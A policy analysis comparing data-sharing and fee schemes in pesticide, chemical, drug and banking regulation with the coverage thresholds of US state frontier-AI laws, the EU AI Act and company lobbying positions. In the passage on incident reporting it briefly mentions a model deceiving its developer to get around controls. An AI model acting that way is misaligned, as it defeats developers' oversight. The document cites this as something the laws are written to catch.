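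Arbitrators have used both methods. In 1994, according to Just, a panel set Drexel's share of the cost of Ciba-Geigy's studies of atrazine, another weedkiller, at 5.5%, or about $808,000. Ciba-Geigy had asked for 25%. In 2001 another panel ordered Griffin to pay Cheminova $13.3 million for citing 118 studies of the insecticide malathion. Griffin had argued that its smaller market share justified a discount, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002), but the panel split the cost almost equally because both companies had the same opportunity to compete.

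The panel was right that market shares are hard to predict and that a company might hold back sales to reduce its bill. Just's figures suggest that the choice between the two methods matters a lot for competition, because newcomers typically start with 2–5% of the market and charge less than the original company. Coil thought the choice would matter little. Just also models the trade-off between the incentive to develop new pesticides and the benefits of later competition, and finds that the newcomer should pay a small share of the bill when testing is expensive or entry is unlikely.

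Griffin got its registration in 1998 and sold malathion for about three years before it learned what it owed for the studies it had cited. This gave Griffin quick access to the market, but few small companies could borrow money while facing a bill that might be $1 million or $13 million. *Think Before You Cite*, a note to applicants from the law firm Taft, warns that they may not know what they will owe for a study when they cite it.

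The uncertainty can also keep a company from registering at all. Taft's *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs* describes how Albaugh wanted to import atrazine but could not agree on a price with Syngenta, Ciba-Geigy's successor. Albaugh instead became a distributor under Drexel's registration and agreed to pay half of Drexel's future data costs. Syngenta later submitted 190 more studies for a new EPA review. When Drexel billed Albaugh $750,000, Albaugh ended the contract and stopped importing atrazine.

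A clear formula seems to prevent many of these disputes. The American law on toxic substances, which covers industrial chemicals, divides testing costs by market share. EPA said in a 1990 statement, quoted by Just, that companies testing under that law had always worked out the sharing themselves. Health Canada's *Agreement for Data Compensation under section 66* (2025) instead tries to limit delay by setting periods for negotiation and arbitration, and it allows 30 days for taking a dispute to an arbitrator.

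### Why access has to come before the price

By Just's estimate, delaying generic atrazine by one year would have been worth about $42 million to the original manufacturer, assuming that farmers' demand barely responds to price. The manufacturer said its studies had cost $14.7 million, so a year of delay would have been worth almost three times as much as full repayment for them. If EPA had waited for the companies to agree, the manufacturer would have had a strong incentive to prolong the negotiations.

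Competition did arrive for several old pesticides. The prices of six fell by 10% to 39% after generics entered the market, according to Just. The price of Sutan, a brand of butylate and the product on which PPG owed its royalty, fell least. A royalty would be expected to limit the price drop, though one product is weak evidence that it did.

The scheme did less for companies that invent pesticides. The first company to register a new active ingredient must still pay for all the tests, and the number of companies with small pesticide operations fell from 16 in 1972 to 6 in 1989.

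Sharing did not lower the safety standard, since EPA demands the same evidence for a copy as for the original. But a bad study does more damage when several products depend on it, so regulators that let companies share studies have a stronger reason to check them. In the 1970s, American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory, had falsified many of the studies that companies used to register pesticides.

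### One registration per chemical in the EU

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, took effect in 2007 and provides for the sharing of safety data on industrial chemicals in general. Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Companies with the same substance register jointly. A lead company submits the main safety data, and the others buy a "letter of access" for the right to rely on it.

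The required tests and ECHA's fees both increase with tonnage. The fees below were set in 2015 for a company that joins a shared registration. A microenterprise has fewer than 10 employees and at most €2 million in revenue or assets.

| Tonnes a year | Safety data required | Standard fee | Fee for a microenterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Basic properties and short-term hazards | €1,304 | €65 |
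| 10–100 | More toxicity tests and a chemical safety report | €3,506 | €175 |
| 100–1,000 | Longer-term toxicity tests | €9,376 | €469 |
| Over 1,000 | The fullest set | €25,274 | €1,264 |

Tonnage is a sensible measure here because more of a chemical usually means more exposure. This fits Bradford's advice to measure size by whatever increases a rule's benefit. But a few kilograms of a very toxic substance can do more harm than many tonnes of a mild one. The EU partly allowed for this by setting an earlier registration deadline for substances known to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm.

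The discounts apply only to ECHA's fee. A letter of access can cost tens of thousands of euros, and the other companies with the same substance set its price. If a microenterprise importing 5 tonnes a year has to pay €20,000 for the letter, the discount cuts its fee from €1,304 to €65 but reduces its total cost by only about 6%, from €21,304 to €20,065.

The European Commission's first review of REACH, in 2013, found that small companies were struggling with the costs and with the lack of transparency in how companies shared them. The Commission cut the fees that year, but complaints about letters of access continued. Some companies had to pay a lump sum without learning which studies or administrative costs it covered.

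In 2016 the Commission issued stricter rules on data sharing. Companies have to itemize the cost of each study and list administrative costs separately. A newcomer pays only for the data that its own tonnage requires. Every agreement must also include a way to reimburse earlier members when new ones join, unless all the members agree to leave it out.

Reimbursement solves a problem that Just identifies in pesticide law. If studies cost €12 million and each newcomer pays an equal share on arrival, the first pays €6 million, the second €4 million and the third €3 million, so each would prefer the others to go first. With reimbursement, all four companies, including the original one, end up paying €3 million each. The first newcomer still has to raise €6 million up front, which may be the hardest part for a small company.

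The 2016 rules leave the price to negotiation between the owner of the studies and the newcomer. If negotiations fail, ECHA decides whether each side has made enough effort, and it can let the newcomer rely on the existing studies. The owner can then claim a share of the cost in a national court. As in pesticide law, the owner cannot use the price to block access, but a small company first has to negotiate seriously and document that it did.

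By the final deadline for existing chemicals, in May 2018, about 13,600 companies had registered some 21,500 substances. ECHA found gaps in the data in most of the registrations it examined closely, although it tended to pick suspicious ones. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum share of registrations that ECHA must check from 5% to 20%. Sharing data may have contributed to the gaps, because companies that buy a letter of access have little reason to question the lead company's work. Weak checking is a simpler explanation, since ECHA had accepted registrations without judging whether the science was adequate.

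### Generic-drug fees

The FDA charges the generic drug industry for reviewing its products. When the fees began in 2012, every American plant making finished generic drugs paid the same amount, regardless of its sales. By fiscal year 2017, the fee was $258,646 a year. A plant with $2 million in sales paid 13% of its revenue, and one with $500 million paid 0.05%. Plants started paying as soon as a company named them in an application, before they had an approved generic to sell.

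Small manufacturers and contractors that make drugs for other companies objected, and in 2017 Congress changed the system by adding a yearly fee that depends on how many approved generics a company and its affiliates own. In fiscal year 2018 a company with 20 or more paid $1,590,792, one with 6 to 19 paid 40% of that, and one with 5 or fewer paid 10%. Contractors' plants paid a third of the normal plant fee, and no plant paid until the FDA had approved a drug it would make.

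The effects varied more than "lower fees for small firms" suggests. The table applies both years' rates to five hypothetical companies with American plants.

| Company | Yearly fees, 2017 | Yearly fees, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| One plant, first application still under review | $258,646 | $0 |
| Contractor with one plant and no drugs of its own | $258,646 | $70,362 |
| One plant, one approved drug | $258,646 | $370,166 |
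| No plant, one approved drug | $0 | $159,079 |
| Ten plants, 200 approved drugs | $2,586,460 | $3,701,662 |

The companies in the third and last rows pay 43% more, partly because Congress had increased the total the FDA collects by about half. The contractor and the company waiting for its first approval clearly benefit. For an entrant, the timing of the fee probably matters more than its size, since a company with nothing to sell has to pay out of its investors' money. But the fee for filing an application also rose, from $70,480 to $171,823, which offset part of the benefit.

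The fee also rises sharply from one size class to the next. A company with five approved drugs that gains a sixth owes another $477,238 a year, so it might sell an old approval or delay a new one. A charge per approved drug would avoid this jump.

Changing the fees did not relax any safety requirement. The FDA reviews a small company's application against the same standard as a large one's and inspects both companies' plants. Scaling fees to company size is therefore safer than scaling safety requirements, provided the regulator still collects enough to do its work.

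### Banks' joint checking services

Banks have to verify who their customers are and watch for money laundering, and they duplicate much of this work. If a company has accounts at four banks, all four collect the same ownership documents. In 2019, six large Nordic banks, including Nordea and Danske Bank, founded a joint venture, later called Invidem, to collect this information once, but they closed it within a few years.

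Invidem had to satisfy six banks with different systems and different views of what counted as a sufficient check. EU law also leaves each bank responsible for its own customers, even when it relies on someone else's information. A bank that would be fined for a mistake has good reason to check again, and each repeated check reduces the saving. If a full check costs €100 and the shared service charges €40, a bank saves €60 by trusting the result but loses money if it spends more than €60 on its own checks.

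In 2020, five Dutch banks set up a more ambitious venture, Transactie Monitoring Nederland, which combined their payment data to find suspicious patterns that no single bank could see, such as money passing quickly through accounts at three banks. Sharing promised better detection as well as lower costs. But the Dutch data protection authority objected to plans for wider monitoring, calling it mass surveillance, and the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering law allowed banks to share much less than the venture needed. The banks cut it back that year.

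Large banks owned both ventures, so a new bank would have depended on its competitors for access and terms, although neither failure shows that the owners wanted to exclude small rivals.

### When sharing lowers the barrier

| Scheme | Who owns the shared asset | Who sets the price | When an entrant gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide studies | The company that submitted them | The two companies, or arbitrators | After exclusive use ends, before the price is settled |
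| REACH registrations | The companies that paid for the data | Those companies, under cost-sharing rules | After buying a letter of access, or with ECHA's permission if talks fail |
| Generic-drug reviews | The FDA | Congress, by formula | On applying |
| Bank checks | Large banks | The owners | On the owners' terms |

Sharing safety work saves money only if the regulator accepts it in place of the newcomer's own. EPA accepts it, but bank supervisors still hold each bank responsible even when banks share the work. The products also have to be similar enough for one test to cover both, as two batches of atrazine are. Two AI models trained separately may not be that similar, so AI developers could probably share test methods and equipment more easily than results.

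A company that owns safety data should not be able to withhold it from a new competitor while the two argue about money. Pesticide law prevents this even though the original company still owns its studies, so public ownership isn't essential. The price also has to be predictable. A formula based on cost and market share would let a small company plan for the bill, and instalments would help one that has no sales yet.

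Someone other than the participants has to check the shared work. Competitors that each run their own tests may catch one another's mistakes, and sharing removes that protection. Part of the money saved on duplicate tests should therefore pay for closer inspection of the test everyone relies on.

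## The legal texts: whom frontier AI rules cover

A small developer needs shared tests or a lower fee only if a rule applies to it. The text of a rule shows whom it binds, but not what compliance costs or how much harm the rule prevents. The table compares three state laws, the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a proposal that Anthropic (2026) wrote mainly for the US federal government.

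| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU AI Act | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027, framework and audits in 2028 | August 2025 | Not law |
| Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25, or designation by the Commission | Over 10^25 |
| Company size | Over $500m revenue for heavier duties | Same as California | Same as California | No test | Over $500m AI revenue, or over $1bn a year on AI research and development |
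| Duties below the line | Basic facts about each model, incident reports within 15 days | Same, but within 72 hours | Same, but within 72 hours | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | None |
| Duties above the line | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | Same, plus registration and a fee | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Framework, six-monthly risk reports, independent evaluation, security |
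| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Rises with worldwide revenue |
| Review of the line | Yearly advice to the legislature | Yearly report from 2028 | Yearly report from 2029 | Commission can change it | Yearly, by an agency |
| Relief for small firms | Revenue line | Revenue line, exemption for university research | Revenue line, 90 days' grace before the audit duty | Simpler compliance under the code of practice | Revenue and spending lines |

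### Two tiers in the states

The state laws share most of their wording. AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all set the same two thresholds. A company is a frontier developer if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

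New York adopted the revenue threshold late. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the original law counted a developer as large once it had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. An entrant with $200 million in such spending and only $50 million in revenue would have had every duty under that law but has only the lighter ones under the final version. Matching California's text also saves every developer some fixed costs, because one safety framework can probably serve in all three states.

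The lighter duties require very little. The report on each new model must give details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but need not include test results. Most kinds of event qualify as a "critical safety incident" only if someone has suffered harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic's definition is wider because it includes any theft of a covered model's weights, even if no one is hurt.

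These lighter duties also carry no fines. The penalty clauses in California's and New York's laws apply only to large developers, as does the clause in the Illinois bill as passed by the state Senate, published by the Illinois General Assembly. A smaller developer that never reports an incident would break the law without risking a civil penalty under it. Its own staff may be a stronger check, because California and Illinois protect safety employees who report a serious danger, whatever the size of the frontier developer they work for. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

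For large developers, the biggest difference between the states is Illinois's audit requirement. The auditor must have experience in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act and its own framework, but does not have to test the models for dangerous capabilities. A company that promises little in its framework may therefore have a cheaper audit than one that promises a lot.

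New York and Illinois also require large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model there. Unlike a licence, registration does not require officials to judge the model first, so it gives rivals no chance to delay a release by raising objections, the way drug companies did with citizen petitions.

### Fines and fees

A fixed maximum fine is a larger burden for a small company, just as a fixed compliance cost is. The states' $1 million maximum is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. An incumbent might reasonably decide that violating the rules is cheaper than complying, at least if it expects only one fine.

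The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which makes it much harsher for small companies relative to their size. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could pay up to €300 million, or 3%, while one with €50 million could pay up to €15 million, or 30%. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it would probably not fine a small company the maximum, but an investor cannot be sure. Anthropic's proposal to scale penalties with worldwide revenue avoids this problem if its cap has no similar fixed amount.

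Large developers in New York must also pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of running the law, but the act does not define the shares. If the state spent $6 million and six developers split it equally, each would pay $1 million. If they split it by revenue, a developer with 1% of the group's revenue would pay $60,000. Neither amount would drive out a company with $500 million in revenue, though the choice of formula would matter more if a state used the same clause to pay for testing.

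### "And" versus "or"

A rule that joins two triggers with "and" covers fewer companies than either trigger would alone, and one that joins them with "or" covers more. The next table applies the rules to five invented developers, all selling in the EU. It also includes Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative trigger, which covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

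| Developer | State laws | EU systemic-risk duties | Anthropic's proposal | $1bn spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $10bn revenue, $8bn research spending | Heavier duties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entrant without sales: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $2bn research spending | Lighter duties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mid-sized developer: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $600m revenue, $400m research spending | None | Yes | Yes | No |
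| Retailer's AI unit: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no AI revenue, $50bn group revenue, $700m research spending | Heavier duties | Yes | No | No |
| Low-spending developer: 5 × 10^24 FLOP, $20m revenue, $60m research spending | None | Only if the Commission designates its model | No | No |

Anthropic's proposal accepts high research spending as an alternative to high AI revenue, and the main effect is to cover companies like the entrant without sales. The state laws impose their heavier duties only on companies with both a large training run and high revenue, so this entrant escapes them. Anthropic's proposal also requires a large training run, but the entrant's $2 billion budget meets its spending test. Duties that cost $10 million a year would take 0.5% of that budget, which would hardly drive the company out of the market.

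The mid-sized developer has more reason to prefer the state laws. Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of theirs, and $10 million would be 2.5% of this developer's research budget. The EU has no size test, so its systemic-risk duties can apply to a company that has spent only tens of millions of euros on training and has no revenue.

Requiring models to exceed a cost threshold as well as a compute threshold can also shrink a law's coverage over time. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the original New York law as covering models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computing. Suppose a training run above that compute threshold costs $120 million. If computing prices halve, the same run costs $60 million, and the law no longer covers the resulting model even though it is just as capable. If compute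 is the only condition, falling prices widen coverage, because more developers can afford to cross the threshold.

### Parents, affiliates and the calendar

Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a large company from escaping the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. It also means the retailer's AI unit has those duties before it sells anything. Anthropic counts only revenue derived from AI, which spares the retailer but requires someone to decide how much of an advertising business's income, for example, comes from AI. Most technology giants would meet the spending trigger however that revenue was counted.

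The state laws define an affiliate by control, so a developer's obligations can depend on its ownership structure. Suppose two start-ups each have a frontier model and $50 million in revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue buys the first outright and pays $2 billion for 30% of the second. The first start-up becomes a large developer, while the second probably does not, if its investor lacks control. The two may have the same money to spend on safety, but the second has a lighter legal burden, which gives large companies a reason to invest in start-ups without buying them.

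Using revenue from the previous calendar year also creates a delay. If an entrant earns $30 million in 2027 and releases a very successful model in January 2028, it will not count as large until January 2029, even if it earns $900 million in 2028. Illinois then allows another 90 days before the audit duty begins. The delay at least gives a new company time to hire compliance staff.

### Modified models

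Under the state laws, a developer must add the compute for later training to the original total. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then improves it with another 2 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold.

The answer seems to change when a different company modifies the model. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses 10^23 more to remove its safeguards. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", so the start-up appears not to be covered, because it used only a thousandth of the threshold. The Illinois definition lacks those words and is less clear. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

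These rules protect thousands of small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, which helps competition. But the compute used for a modification is a poor guide to the danger it adds. Removing a model's safeguards, for example, can take little compute and still make the model more dangerous.

New York's original law went a little further by also covering cheaper models that a developer derived from a frontier model, if they had similar capabilities and cost more than $5 million in computing. But it counted a developer as large only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a newcomer that spent $6 million on one derived model would not have been covered. The clause therefore mainly applied to additional models from companies that were already large, and the final law dropped it.

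### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law should apply to companies rather than individual models, because the features of a single model are an increasingly bad guide to risk. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from reasoning at length before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, so a law with that threshold would not have covered it.

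Training compute is also getting harder to define. Legislators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the compute one model uses to produce training data for another. If a covered model produces a way to train its successor with much less compute, they would have to decide whether the successor is covered too. Two states could decide differently and so disagree about whether the same model is covered.

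Some risks do not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models: a highly capable agent that has no knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass its own tests, but the two could be dangerous together. A developer might also let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Rules about the properties of individual models would not address either failure.

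A high spending trigger, by contrast, covers a small group of companies that changes more slowly than their models do. It exempts small companies by design and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on the frontier. It also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model, because a company can report regularly on the capabilities it has found across all its systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this approach with banking, where one failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

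This is a strong case for making companies responsible for more than testing each model. SB 53 already does this in part by requiring a large developer's framework to cover security, internal governance and the company's own use of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan say combining a model-based trigger with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step.

Spending is also hard to measure, which weakens the case for using it as the trigger. Suppose a developer buys $3 billion of chips that last three years and uses half of them for research. If the law counts the purchase when it happens, the developer's research spending is $1.5 billion in the first year, which is above the $1 billion threshold. If the law spreads the cost over three years, the figure is $500 million a year, which is below it. Accountants have more practice with such questions than legislators have with training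 compute, but the law would still need to specify which method applies.

### The capable developer with a small budget

The low-spending developer in the table escapes every rule except a possible EU designation, even if its model is dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that company-based rules may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They suggest a separate set of company-based rules if only a manageable number of firms can build such systems, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if many can.

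As with a revenue threshold, how much this gap reduces safety depends on what developers with small budgets can build. If they remain well short of dangerous capabilities, a high spending threshold is better for competition than the other triggers.

A capability trigger would close the gap directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that it would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring new duties. That incentive would be much weaker if a public body or independent evaluator ran the tests. The EU comes closest to a capability trigger, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it finds that the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But someone first has to notice the model and gather evidence of its capabilities.

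Reviews of these thresholds could narrow or widen the gap. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year so that the law applies to developers who are "themselves at the frontier". If the largest training runs grow to 10^28 FLOP, this instruction would favour raising the threshold, which could exempt a developer at 10^27 FLOP whose model is as capable as before. Anthropic's reasoning is better for preventing catastrophes. It expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense.

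### How many developers the rules cover

There is no official count yet of the companies that meet any of these triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in July 2025 that there were 5 to 10 American frontier developers, but they were describing the frontier in general, not the companies above a particular threshold. The EU code's expert drafters had 5 to 15 companies in mind, which was also an assumption rather than a count.

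New York should soon publish the first official list of covered developers, because its RAISE Act requires officials to publish the names of large developers that register. Registration has opened, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and the attorney general has announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any covered company.

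The list will leave out frontier developers below the revenue threshold, whose entry and survival matter most for competition. Outsiders could look for the reports these companies must publish with each new model, but the reports do not have to state training compute. If a small developer publishes nothing, it may have stayed below 10^26 FLOP or ignored the law. In its yearly review, California must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Requiring developers to disclose their training compute to the state would be an easy way to make that possible.

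## The lobbying record: who asks for which AI rules

The leading AI companies have published conflicting proposals for frontier regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares those of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and finds that the most consequential disagreement is over whether to slow or stop frontier development.

### What each company asked for

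| Company | Who checks the models | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | A government agency, possibly only through a court |
| OpenAI | A government testing centre and independent auditors | Not stated |
| Google | Audit firms that report to an industry-funded body | Unclear; developers certify their own compliance |
| Meta | The government, which receives models during training | Nobody |
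| Microsoft (2023) | A licensing agency | The licensing agency |

Anthropic wants a way to block or deter dangerous releases and offers several options. In the most detailed one, an agency could act if a developer had not published its required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, lacked independence, or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer or bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use. Anthropic also opposes any federal law that overrides state laws, unless it is at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal.

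OpenAI is more cautious, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing US government office, to be the central testing body, but does not say whether the office could halt a release. It treats state laws as a step toward a national standard and says each should require a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits.

Meta rejects review before release, arguing that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". Instead, it offers to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

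Smaller developers object to the leaders' role in writing the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of making AI safe (The Canadian Press, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026). In July 2026, Cohere had signed a letter from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supporting open-weight models, as had AI's biggest companies except Anthropic (Nichols, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, 2026).

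### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, a private body that would write and enforce binding rules for its members. The members would pay for it, and a federal agency would supervise it and could veto its decisions. One of Google's models is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. A private body could pay market salaries and so hire people who understand the technology.

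Any company that has developed a frontier model would have to join. Google would start with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and quickly replace it with a capability trigger based on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with weapons. It proposes no revenue test, so an entrant without sales would have the same duties as Google.

At first, auditors would check only whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. Developers could respond to the findings before the auditor finalized the report, which would then go to FARO in confidence. Once technical standards existed, auditors could examine the models themselves.

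The main risk is that the largest members would run the body. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives, but Google does not say how many seats each group would get or how members would split the cost. On a nine-member board, the companies would need one independent director's vote to win if they held four seats, and three if they held two.

Gondwe (2026) also objects, in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, that the board would have to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". A regulator with that instruction may find it hard to delay a release when the evidence is incomplete.

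Government supervision matters most when members can use the rules against outsiders. Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, which sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by active market participants has no antitrust immunity unless the state actively supervises it. An agency that can veto FARO's rules but rarely reads them would give outsiders little protection.

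### The charge of capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs many AI start-ups, had similarly warned that some AI executives wanted a government-protected cartel, safe from start-ups and open-weight models. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reports critics' more specific claim that the safety push aims to sideline American companies that favour open models.

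Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that start-ups are among the company's most important customers, and that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, spares small developers. The first point is only a partial answer, because frontier rules don't burden the start-ups that buy access to Anthropic's models to build products. They burden only those that train their own frontier models and so compete with Anthropic.

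Anthropic's opponents have commercial interests too. According to a news report quoted by Techdirt, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that tighter restrictions would cement Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead. Several of these companies make open-weight models or sell hardware to businesses that use them. The report says they quietly built a case that open models were good for the world and for American innovation.

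Both sides have also spent heavily on elections. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were early backers of Leading the Future, a political group that announced more than $100 million in 2025 to oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports such laws.

### What would an excluder ask for?

A company that wants to shut out its rivals should ask for different rules than a company that wants safety, but most of the actual requests would be much the same under either motive.

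| Request | Would a company seeking exclusion make it? | Would a company seeking safety make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt developers with low revenue and spending (Anthropic) | Yes, if its main rivals are larger | Yes, if it thinks small developers cannot build dangerous models |
| Cover every frontier developer, whatever its size (Google) | Yes, if compliance is expensive | Yes |
| License models and data centres (Microsoft, 2023) | Yes, especially if it already owns data centres | Yes |
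| Let an agency block dangerous models (Anthropic) | Yes, if it expects its own models to pass | Yes |
| No review before release (Meta) | No | Only if it thinks delay is the greater danger |

The usual defence against a charge of regulatory capture is that the proposed rules exempt small firms. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposed such exemptions and invited start-ups to say where the thresholds should be, which suggests that the company is not trying to harm start-ups in general. But a company gains most from removing its closest competitors, so one that wanted to exclude them would set the threshold just low enough to cover them and exempt everyone smaller.

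Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to want safety or to want to exclude competitors. If 60% of companies seeking safety would ask to exempt small firms, but only 20% of those seeking exclusion would, the request makes safety three times as likely as exclusion to be the motive. But if 50% of those seeking exclusion would ask, because the exemption deflects criticism and requires them to give up little, the request moves the odds in favor of safety only from even to 6 to 5.

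Restrictions on open-weight models are just as ambiguous. They would remove cheap competitors, but they also have a safety rationale, since a developer cannot recall a downloaded model and users can strip out its safeguards. The developer duties in Anthropic's framework do not ban open weights, but they would probably still affect open models more, because an evaluator has to take a model's safeguards into account when judging its risk. Two equally capable models could get different verdicts if one runs only on its developer's computers and anyone can modify the other.

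This would be justified for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not for one that is only good at programming. If a company also wanted to restrict weak open models, its position would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

The details of a proposal reveal more than its headline about whether it is meant to exclude competitors. A company trying to exclude rivals would want lighter duties for models already on the market, testing that each company has to pay for alone, and a say in whether rivals pass. Anthropic's framework would let the agency restrict existing models and includes public or pooled funding for evaluators, which could make compliance cheaper for entrants. In these respects it looks more like a safety proposal, but its compute threshold covers mid-sized developers that the state laws leave out.

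FARO is harder to judge. Google would let it base some rules on industry best practice and on guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Established developers may therefore already follow many of the rules that a new entrant would have to adopt. But writing rules from scratch would be slower, and these companies hold most of the best available knowledge about testing frontier models.

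OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. They would have had little reason to do so if costly safety rules reliably enriched every large developer, as the simplest version of capture theory holds. The economic models predict a more mixed pattern, because a fixed cost only hurts an incumbent unless it drives out a rival or keeps one from entering.

Companies also change their positions as the politics change. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that companies which called themselves "pro-regulation" throughout 2023 have since shown that their support was insincere. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example, proposed licensing to the Senate in May 2023, 15 months before the company opposed SB 1047. A company could also change its position for honest reasons, such as objections to a badly drafted bill.

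Nobody can infer a company's motives from its positions alone. Internal documents would be better evidence, as they were in the antitrust cases over coal and steel conduit. So would the company's support for a rule that costs it more than its rivals.

### Permission to cooperate

Since September 2026 the argument over capture has centred on antitrust law. Safety advocates see the race between developers as a collective action problem, in which each would slow down if the others did but none wants to go first. A Lawfare article quotes an earlier paper by Amanda Askell and others that made this argument. But competitors that agree to delay their products may be breaking the law.

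Amodei wrote that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to slow AI. The complaint relies on public statements like Amodei's and Altman's. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies are asking both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

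A slowdown can be profitable for AI developers even if the models they delay are harmless. Suppose four developers each plan to spend $3 billion on a new model. The models would mostly take customers from one another, so each developer expects only $1 billion in extra revenue. None can stop alone, because it would save $3 billion but lose $4 billion in sales to the other three. If all four agree to wait, each is $2 billion better off, but customers go without better models.

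An agreed slowdown would harm customers rather than outside competitors, who would gain time to catch up. It would hurt entrants only if its members also persuaded the government to impose the slowdown on everyone else, or kept shared safety tools to themselves.

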